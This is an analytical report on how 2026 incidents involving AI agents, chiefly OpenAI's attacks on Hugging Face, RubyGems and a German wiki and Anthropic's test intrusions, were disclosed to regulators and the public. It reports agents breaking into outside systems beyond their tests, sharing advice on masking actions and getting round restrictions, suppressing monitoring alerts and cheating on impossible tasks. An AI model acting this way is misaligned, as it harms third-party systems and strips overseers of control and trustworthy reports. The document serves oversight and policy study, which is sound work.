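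If OpenAI knew in June, its choice caused most of the delay, whatever its motive. If it learned only in August, most of the delay occurred because the problem went undetected, and the company's choice accounts for the last few weeks.

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is possible, since 22 June and 9 July are 17 days apart. But OpenAI was best placed to prevent the attack, and on her account it already had the information. The researchers also think that a different model made the wiki edits. It is less clear how Hugging Face could have used the news that agents were filling up a German wiki, but a public warning could still have helped indirectly if outside criticism had led OpenAI to review its other tests before running them.

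### RubyGems

The security team at RubyGems, a public library of reusable code for the programming language Ruby, warned users quickly. Willison's *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) quotes a 12 May post by team member Maciej Mensfeld describing a major attack involving hundreds of packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the first malicious uploads came on 5 May and that more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026).

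The public did not learn whose agents were responsible until 11 September, 122 days after Mensfeld's post. Three of the four DseWiki researchers linked the packages to OpenAI, partly because many had "oai" in their names or author details. Willison found the resemblance to the DseWiki agents' work more convincing than the "oai" labels. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems during training to reach the internet and retrieve public information.

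The researchers say that OpenAI had not previously told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison suggests that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents had given it reason to look, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. OpenAI's prompt confirmation in September shows that it could identify the agents once somebody had pointed to the right place. It doesn't establish whether anyone at the company had looked before, so both explanations remain possible.

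An early warning might have helped RubyGems more than it would have helped DseWiki. TechRadar reports that on 12 May the agents tried to exploit a security flaw that nobody else discovered until July. RubyGems told the researchers it had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but the researchers say they can't entirely rule out that someone did. According to Euractiv, OpenAI says it has been unable to confirm that its agents tried to exploit any security flaws. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's logs may have contained evidence of a serious weakness in software that other organisations depend on, about two months before RubyGems fixed it.

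RubyGems knew about the flood of packages but not about the flaw or the developer, so it could not have included either in its public warning. It would have needed OpenAI's account to learn about them sooner.

### The Medicare portal and Gemini

An OpenAI agent was active on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government was told 84 days later, on 10 September. Because the government runs Medicare, this notice reached both an authority and the affected organisation.

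The date OpenAI discovered this incident is unknown. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, a notice on 10 September would have been on time only if the company had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. That is possible, because OpenAI was then reviewing its agents' past activity. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the review also led the company to disclose in late September that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The review makes late detection a plausible explanation for much of the 84 days, but it doesn't rule out a period of deliberate silence.

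Less is known about Google. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this publicly in September, 93 to 152 days later, after a press report. Google must have known at least the basic facts before it confirmed them, perhaps only briefly, and could have published them sooner. It is unclear whether Google had known since May, or whether it had told the three companies or any authority.

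### What the European Commission heard

On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the incidents in their two July announcements "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express. In the Hugging Face case, this can only refer to OpenAI's part in the attack, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was responsible and announced this on 21 July, so if the official was right, it told the Commission within about a day.

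That would comfortably meet the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI told the Commission about the attack, though it isn't certain that it was legally obliged to. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the AI Act's testing exemption probably exempts the attack from the reporting duty, while Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were discussing whether the Act needed an update.

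Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI also reported DseWiki. Spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about the wiki at a Commission briefing on 7 September, three days after the researchers published. According to ABC Color, he said the Commission was aware of the incident and confirmed that it had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. He would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web took this to mean a report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki, citing its own article about the same briefing.

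The two outlets drew opposite conclusions from the same remarks. In the words ABC Color quotes, Regnier did not specify which incident the report concerned. The Commission had confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it about Hugging Face, as the Spanish news agency EFE reported, so Regnier's statement could have been true even if OpenAI had never filed anything about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, and Euractiv repeated that the wiki had gone unreported.

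Some evidence suggests that Regnier meant the wiki incident. He was answering a question about the wiki, so an answer about a different incident would have been odd. His refusal to give a date would also be odd if he meant the July notification, which the Commission had openly acknowledged. But he might have meant a formal report on Hugging Face that followed the first notification, since officials had said on 31 July that both companies would be sending more information.

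OpenAI probably did not report the wiki incident. The Hugging Face incident is the only one of the company's incidents for which a notice to the Commission is well established. If OpenAI did not report the wiki, Hennis is mistaken in arguing that it filed a report it may not have been required to file. His doubts about whether the wiki met the legal definition would still help explain why the company filed nothing.

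The refusal to give a date would matter much more if The Next Web were right. Outsiders already know that the Commission had a notice about Hugging Face by 23 July. If OpenAI discovered the wiki activity on 22 June and the Code's 15-day limit applied, a report would have been due by 7 July. A report in September would have been two months late, and nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI could have known.

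The Commission then asked for more information than the companies had volunteered. By 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC Color. Constantin quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

These requests came about a month after the July briefings, partly because the AI Office could not compel answers until 2 August. They show that early notice had not given officials everything they needed, and they did not lead to a public account of any incident.

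### Reports to California

There is no confirmation that Cal OES received a report about any of the six incidents. The strongest evidence concerns the Hugging Face incident, which a Cal OES official told legislators was below SB 53's threshold. OpenAI could still have told the office about it voluntarily, and a member of the public could have reported any of the six through the state's portal.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already explained in July why the law might not apply. The attack had not caused the harm that most kinds of critical safety incident require, so only the kind involving deception of the developer could apply. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The incident arguably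 met that condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The DseWiki incident meets the deception criterion slightly better, since the agents exchanged advice about masking their actions and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. The case for catastrophic risk is weaker, because the agents were doing ordinary web searches and the damage was to a disused website. If nobody was hurt in the other four incidents, the case for catastrophic risk would be weak there too. In all six cases, a developer could have concluded that it did not have to report the incident to California.

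The legal threshold therefore probably explains why California had no right to be told, but not why the public heard late. Suppose that SB 53 had covered the wiki and that OpenAI discovered the activity on 22 June. The company would have had until 7 July to report it, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Cal OES would have had to read the report, see that similar tests might be dangerous, and persuade OpenAI to stop them, because it lacks clear power to order a halt. Even with a lower threshold, the state could have received the report before the attack and still not prevented it.

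Officials in Brussels heard in July about an attack by OpenAI's models that the San Francisco company had no clear duty to report to California. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, 72 days after the company discovered its role in the attack. According to CBS News, the subpoena covered a wider set of incidents and risks. The subpoena suggests that Bonta lacked details that a good incident report would have contained, but prosecutors also subpoena documents about facts they already know, for use in court.

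Cal OES's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027, may not show who was told about the 2026 incidents, or when. An empty summary would mean only that the office had reviewed no report it counted as a critical safety incident. If the summary does list an incident, readers may not be able to tell which one it was.

### How much delay confidentiality caused

Publishing every incident report on arrival would have brought the Hugging Face warning forward by about a day at most, because OpenAI announced the incident itself so soon after informing the Commission. It would have made no difference for RubyGems in Europe, because there was no formal report to publish. If Euractiv is right, there was none for DseWiki either.

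Confidentiality could have mattered more in the Anthropic case. The Commission knew about the three intrusions before 30 July, but how long before is unknown. If Anthropic told it a day earlier, confidentiality delayed the public warning by a day. If Anthropic told it in June, a public warning then could have given other developers weeks to check their own tests. It would also have helped the three affected organisations if Anthropic had not yet contacted them. It is impossible to tell whether any authority held back a warning about the Medicare and Gemini incidents, because the dates are missing.

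Commission officials did answer questions once an incident was public and journalists knew what to ask. They confirmed OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face two days after the company's announcement, commented on the wiki three days after the researchers' report, and confirmed after seven days that there was no RubyGems report. The Commission's silence about dates has also made it harder to judge whether companies reported on time, even where it did not delay the warning.

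By the end of July the Commission knew that models from two developers had broken into outside organisations during tests. All six incidents had begun by then, so an alert could not have prevented them. But a general notice asking developers to search their logs for similar behaviour might have helped OpenAI discover the RubyGems and Medicare portal incidents several weeks sooner, and it could have been written without confidential details. It is not known whether the AI Office sent such a notice privately.

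These six cases are weak evidence of how often official secrecy delays a warning, because they would not include an incident that a developer reported in confidence and nobody else discovered.

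## How many incidents stay unpublished

Nobody outside government can count the AI incident reports that regulators hold but have not released. The closest figure covers one company and comes from a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office of more than 80 times it lost control of its AI agents. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the day of the filing, according to the state's figures in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

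If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had published at most a third of the incidents it knew about, and at least 54 were unpublished.

### What OpenAI told the Attorney General

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". That sentence doesn't define losing control or give the period in which the incidents happened. IBTimes UK doesn't explain how the state arrived at its figure of 27.

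Bonta's office has used the larger figure more loosely elsewhere. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office also called it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). These phrases don't mean the same thing. If an agent reached the internet during a supposedly offline test and only looked up a fact, OpenAI lost control of it, but few people would call that a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

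No court has tested these allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but may not know them first-hand. The figure of 80 probably has firmer support than most of the complaint, because OpenAI gave it to the same office that is now suing. But "lost control" may be the state's paraphrase of a milder description, and OpenAI could contest that wording.

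Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, complained that the state had singled the company out for a problem that all the big AI labs have found. He told the Associated Press that since the Hugging Face attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (the fullest version is in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). In his quoted remarks, he neither disputed the two figures nor explained why they differ.

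KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. No comparable total has come out for either company, so OpenAI could have published a larger or smaller share of its incidents than they have.

### Why the real gap could be smaller or larger

The two figures may use different units. OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to the German wiki over several weeks, and a company could log that as one incident, one per test run, or one per burst of activity. Suppose OpenAI counted 81 test runs, while the state counted 27 public disclosures. If 17 disclosures each described one run and the other 10 each described four, OpenAI would have published 57 of the 81 incidents, or 70%. But if OpenAI grouped many escapes into one incident when it answered the state and described them one by one in public,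 it would have published less than a third.

Some of the unpublished incidents may not have affected anyone outside the companies involved. The state describes incidents "during testing", including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own infrastructure. In a case like that, there is no supplier or website owner to notify, though other developers could still learn from it.

In October, Pusateri said that OpenAI was continuing a broader review of its models' activity and had notified affected organisations, so some of the 54 may be cases it was still investigating and meant to publish. Without dates for the individual incidents, an outsider can't tell a two-week delay from a decision to say nothing.

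The total of 80 can include only the incidents OpenAI found out about. Outsiders were first to publish the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems and the messages on the German wiki. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. When it learned of the other two is disputed or unknown, so its own monitoring had caught at most two of the three before outsiders pointed to them. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they suggest that the true number of incidents is higher than 80. OpenAI also reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the complaint as the Associated Press describes it.

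The 54 incidents stayed unpublished because OpenAI had no clear duty to report them and had not chosen to describe them, not because of California's secrecy rules. The state got the figure of 80 through an investigation, and there is no sign that Cal OES had received reports of these incidents under SB 53. Most of them probably fell below the law's threshold, as the Cal OES official said the Hugging Face attack did. Even if Cal OES had published every report on the day it arrived, the public might have learned of none of the 54.

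### Why the state used older laws

Bonta sued under two general laws that don't mention AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers harm to a community or to a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

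Under these laws, the state doesn't have to prove that anybody died or that an event was a "critical safety incident", the question that has limited SB 53. Its Unfair Competition Law claim relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. The unpublished incidents are useful evidence for that claim, since a company that had lost control of its agents dozens of times would have had trouble honestly giving such assurances. How useful they are depends on their dates, which are missing, because an incident from September can't show that OpenAI misled anybody in May.

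The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation it proves. If a court treated each of 81 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $405,000. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. The state is also asking for an order to change how OpenAI operates and for the profits from the alleged misconduct. None of these remedies would by itself make the 54 incidents public, although a judge's order or a settlement could require disclosure.

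### What a subpoena obtains and who gets to read it

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state says it received a "smattering of publicly available information" from OpenAI, along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. SB 53 requires very little in an incident report, but a report must include a date and a plain description. Eighty-one such reports would have given Bonta's office more information than it says it had after an investigation.

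Some of OpenAI's few dozen external communications may have been notices to organisations that its agents had affected. An incident can therefore go unpublished even though the people who most needed to know about it were told. The total of 80 doesn't show how often that happened.

Information obtained by subpoena can also stay unpublished. California's public-records law exempts the Attorney General's investigation files from disclosure, and the state's Government Code generally forbids officials to disclose confidential business information obtained by investigative subpoena, with exceptions that include testimony in court. The figure of 80 became public because Bonta put it in a complaint, which anyone can normally read. If he had closed his investigation without suing, the figure might have stayed in his files.

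More may come out as the case goes on. California courts presume that their records are open, and a party that wants to seal one has to show an overriding interest. But that presumption doesn't cover documents that the two sides only exchange while preparing for trial, so a list of incidents would usually become public only if somebody relied on it at trial or in a motion that decides part of the case. If the parties settle first, the list may never become public.

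So far the lawsuit has revealed that there were more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, but almost nothing about what happened in the ones the company had not disclosed. Several of the episodes IBTimes UK lists from the complaint, including RubyGems and the Australian government websites, had already been public for weeks. The reporting laws are meant to produce the opposite, a summary that describes incidents without naming the developer. The OpenAI count is useless to other developers as a technical warning, but it can be quite useful to a legislator deciding whether SB 53's threshold is too high.

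How investigators draft their questions also affects what they find. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after 15 attorneys general had written to the company. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any other incident that month in which OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to a computer, account or network. This definition covers victims nobody had yet identified, but it would have missed the attack on RubyGems in May and the activity on the Medicare portal in June.

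Alabama also asked for the names of people at OpenAI who had raised safety concerns, as the title of The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* indicates. Those people could explain incidents that the company's documents leave out. But if they had known that a state would ask for their names, they might have been less willing to write their concerns down, leaving investigators with fewer records to subpoena.

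Counting incidents creates a similar problem for companies. OpenAI gave the state a total, and within weeks it was in headlines around the world. A developer that had never searched its logs would have had no number to give. Bonta can reply that he sued partly because of OpenAI's lack of candour, and a court may agree. But a lawyer advising another AI company could still reasonably conclude that an internal tally of lost agents is a liability. Lawsuits can force a company to disclose records it already has, but they may also lead other companies to keep fewer records.

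### Why databases built from news can't fill the gap

Researchers who want industry-wide totals mostly have to use public incident databases, which volunteers and academics compile largely from press reports. An incident enters these databases only after somebody notices it, tells a journalist or publishes an account, and connects it to an AI system. Journalists and the public can't see a report that a regulator keeps confidential, so searching more newspapers doesn't help.

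The third step can take months even when an incident is public. RubyGems announced in May that it was under attack, but nobody publicly connected the attack to OpenAI until September. Five of the six incidents described in the previous section had begun by 30 June 2026, but a database compiled that day would probably have listed none of them under an AI developer's name. A count made in October would have found several more incidents for the first half of the year.

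Public databases are also too broad for this purpose. They include fake videos, wrongful arrests and bad advice from chatbots, most of which no frontier AI law requires anyone to report. If a database gained 500 entries in a year and a regulator received five reports, the difference would not be evidence of concealment. A researcher would first have to pick out the entries that meet the legal definition, often without knowing the facts it depends on, such as whether a model deceived its developer.

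Filings to investors could provide another list for comparison, but companies have to report only the cyber incidents they judge material. If an incident appears in a database but not in the company's filings, the company may have hidden it, or it may have been too small to matter to investors. Companies without publicly traded securities generally don't make these filings.

Most of the countries in the World Internet Conference's comparison lack stable reporting arrangements, so they probably have no official total of incidents to check. A country with such an arrangement may still publish nothing from it.

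### Checking an official total against a public count

Suppose, using invented numbers, that California widens its reporting duty to cover loss-of-control incidents and Cal OES's yearly summary gives a total of 12. A researcher searches the press, company blogs and court filings for the same year and finds 9 incidents that meet the same definition.

The number of secret incidents depends on how many incidents are on both lists. It is 3 only if developers reported all 9 of the public ones.

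| Incidents on both lists | Reported but not public | Public but not reported | Known to somebody | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 0 | 12 | 9 | 21 | No estimate |

The estimated total comes from capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish and epidemiologists use to count cases of disease. Suppose 6 of the 9 public incidents are also in Cal OES's files. The office then has two-thirds of a sample that somebody else collected. If it also has two-thirds of all incidents, its 12 reports imply a total of 18. Fifteen of those are on at least one list, which leaves 3 that neither the office nor the public knows about. The estimate is the official count times the public count, divided by the overlap, or 12 × 9 ÷ 6.

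The lists are so short that one incident fewer in the overlap would raise the estimate from 18 to about 22, and one more would lower it to about 15. The researcher also has to make sure the lists cover the same period, because the summary sorts incidents by when Cal OES reviewed them.

A harder problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent, and they probably aren't. A spectacular break-in is more likely than a minor one both to reach the newspapers and to prompt a report, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. But a developer that has already described an incident on its blog might not bother to report it, which would push the estimate up. The first effect seems likely to be stronger for AI incidents, so the estimate is better treated as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

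California's anonymized summary would prevent even this rough check. It would give a total of 12 but no names or dates, so the researcher couldn't tell which row of the table is correct. The number of incidents known to officials but not the public could be anywhere from 3 to 12.

Cal OES could fix much of this by also publishing how many of the reported incidents were already public when it reviewed them. A statement such as "Twelve incidents, six of them already public" names no company and reveals no trade secret. Outsiders would know the overlap and could see that 3 public incidents had apparently gone unreported. If the official list included all 9 public incidents or none of them, the count would also reveal whether the developers involved had reported. Even then, readers would learn only whether a developer had filed a report on an incident they could already read about.

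Officials could do the same check without publishing either list. SB 53 lets Cal OES share incident reports with appropriate state agencies, so Bonta's office could compare them with whatever OpenAI eventually hands over. Under current law, the overlap might be close to zero. The first yearly summary could list no critical safety incidents for a year in which another part of the state government had learned of more than 80 losses of control at one company, and both figures could be accurate. If the Legislature lowers the threshold, the official total may jump the following year even if agents have become no harder to control.

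## What other developers and outside researchers learn

There is no documented case of a regulator passing an AI incident report, or a lesson drawn from one, to another frontier developer or to independent researchers. It may have happened privately, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires it.

The closest thing to an official route was a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The report described an incident during the institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to analyse the incident too. But the institute isn't a regulator, and it saw the incident first-hand rather than learning of it from a company's confidential report.

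### Agreements between developers

A developer can warn its rivals without involving a regulator. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information with one another. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum made these categories public, but the information members share stays among them.

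A loss-of-control incident may not fit any of the three categories. A model that finds an unknown software flaw and uses it to leave a test has probably shown a dangerous capability. But if someone left a test connected to the internet, the company could decide that this was just an embarrassing mistake and that it had nothing to share. The agreement also doesn't help developers outside the Forum, who in 2025 included xAI and all the Chinese companies.

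No published account shows members using the agreement to share news of any of the 2026 incidents. In answers reproduced in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said it uses incident reports, including ones shared by other organisations, to identify risks. This suggests that organisations share some reports, but not that they do so through the Forum.

Banking and other industries have information-sharing centres where companies pool warnings about attacks. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It is unclear how far the proposal has progressed, and there is no public record of such a centre handling a frontier developer's incident. The proposal concerns security threats to critical infrastructure, so even a working centre might be better at warning a power company about a malicious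 agent than at telling one AI developer about another's faulty test.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

The clearest case of one developer learning from another's incident began with a public announcement. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic attributes the search to OpenAI's disclosure and mentions no private warning.

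Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, which had built the tests. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's announcement had therefore led, within six days, to warnings for companies that had no connection to OpenAI or Hugging Face.

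If these dates are right, nobody at Anthropic had noticed the intrusions, so the company had not been keeping quiet about them since April. The European Commission, which Anthropic briefed before its announcement, could have known for about a week at most, so official confidentiality delayed this public warning by days rather than months.

OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, but Anthropic's had used an internet connection that was open by mistake, so a technical description of the flaw wouldn't have led Anthropic to its own problem. To start looking, Anthropic only needed to know that models could reach real systems from a test that the operators believed was sealed. A regulator could have said that in one sentence without naming a company, but California's first yearly summary isn't due until 164 days after OpenAI's announcement.

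But an anonymous sentence might not have had the same effect. The attack was major news, and Anthropic could expect journalists to ask about its own tests. It is hard to say how much of the response came from the information rather than the publicity.

The first search also missed a fourth intrusion, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, in a set of runs that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

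Later, Anthropic used published details of other companies' incidents to build new tests for its own models, including one inspired by parts of the attack on Hugging Face. In a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A one-sentence warning can prompt a search, but a developer needs much more detail to recreate another company's incident.

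All four intrusions happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain and cites the outlet's earlier report linking one vendor to breaches at three AI labs. A vendor that works for several developers could notice a repeated mistake before any client does, but its contracts may stop it from telling one client about another's incident. Developers can also pass on lessons through their vendors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes precautions requested of every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and some of these organisations may take the same precautions when they test other companies' models.

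Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It is unclear whether Anthropic's appeal influenced these disclosures.

### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood see

Outside researchers usually have to work from what a company publishes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI let three of them examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

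They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but estimates that it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

On their first two visits, the outside researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, and they revised their report substantially. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the first visit, as originally planned, the public would have had a less reliable account.

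OpenAI also set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope.

The agreement didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training either. The Decoder reported that METR had called in July for investigations that would look for root causes in particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which METR acknowledged could take weeks or months. The investigators had six days and no access to the internal model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents, so they could describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but could say little about why OpenAI had produced a model that behaved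 this way. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't public. OpenAI limited the public version of the report to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the internal model was trained. METR paraphrased some of the omitted excerpts.

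METR did keep one safeguard by stating on the first page that, except where the report notes a redaction, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know the statement comes from someone who saw the full version. Regulators could attach a similar statement to a redacted incident report.

The investigators admit that they also worried about future access, since a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. American air accident investigators don't depend on an airline's goodwill in this way.

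They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had made up about 5% of the attackers. The agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

Even so, other developers could use the results. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and METR found that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets had this problem. Another company can check its own tests for impossible tasks without knowing anything confidential about OpenAI.

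Anthropic has agreed to a longer investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. The investigation can cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic will let its employees share confidential information with the investigators.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

In September OpenAI adopted a procedure for publishing some incidents itself. On 5 September, after researchers exposed its agents' use of the German wiki, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for such disclosures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Eleven days later it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases.

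OpenAI's framework covers any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that technical staff decide whether to publish, so OpenAI still decides what outsiders learn.

The deadlines, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes, depend on how much investigation a case needs:

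| Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose, with little further work | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Complex, including cases that may require telling an outside organisation | None |

OpenAI has no deadline for reporting the cases most likely to matter to other organisations. The Hugging Face attack would have been one of these cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI announced that attack the day after discovering its own role, so the lack of a deadline doesn't always mean a long wait. But the wiki incident would probably have been another such case, and OpenAI could again stay silent for 75 days without missing a target. It could fix this by promising a brief first notice within a few days, with the full report to follow.

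Before the framework existed, such reports could take more than three months, as the first six cases show. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so OpenAI published 114, 69 and 38 days after discovery, whereas twelve business days is a little over two weeks.

In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. This seems to be the case that The Indian Express dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven or eight months to discover it and nearly four more to publish it. The new targets would shorten only the time between discovery and publication.

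The framework removes one common reason for delay, because OpenAI says it will publish reports even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. OpenAI also says examples of misalignment may help other developers identify problems they could face as their own systems reach similar capabilities. In one of the six cases, models used a software repository as a message board. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up such boards since at least May, though it's unclear when the researchers first realised this. A report in May or June could have prompted other companies to look for the same behaviour in their own agents before the attack on Hugging Face.

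OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs. It hopes to agree on more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Anthropic is setting up its own process for regular publication. The two companies' reports will be hard to compare until they share criteria. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled how to count recurring failures, as Sidhu and colleagues note. For instance, Anthropic announced three incidents in July that involved six test runs.

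### The evidence needed to find a cause

An investigator explaining an incident has to consider several kinds of cause at once, which Ezell and colleagues divide into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, learning methods and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does.

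Contextual factors, cognitive errors and training could all have contributed to the intrusions by Anthropic's models. The contextual factors were an internet connection that nobody intended and instructions that told the models they had no internet access without saying which systems were off limits. The models then made a cognitive error by misreading signs that their targets were real, and something in their training may have made that error more likely.

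In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of this explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic changed its view after running experiments. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company looked for a single root cause in training but didn't find one.

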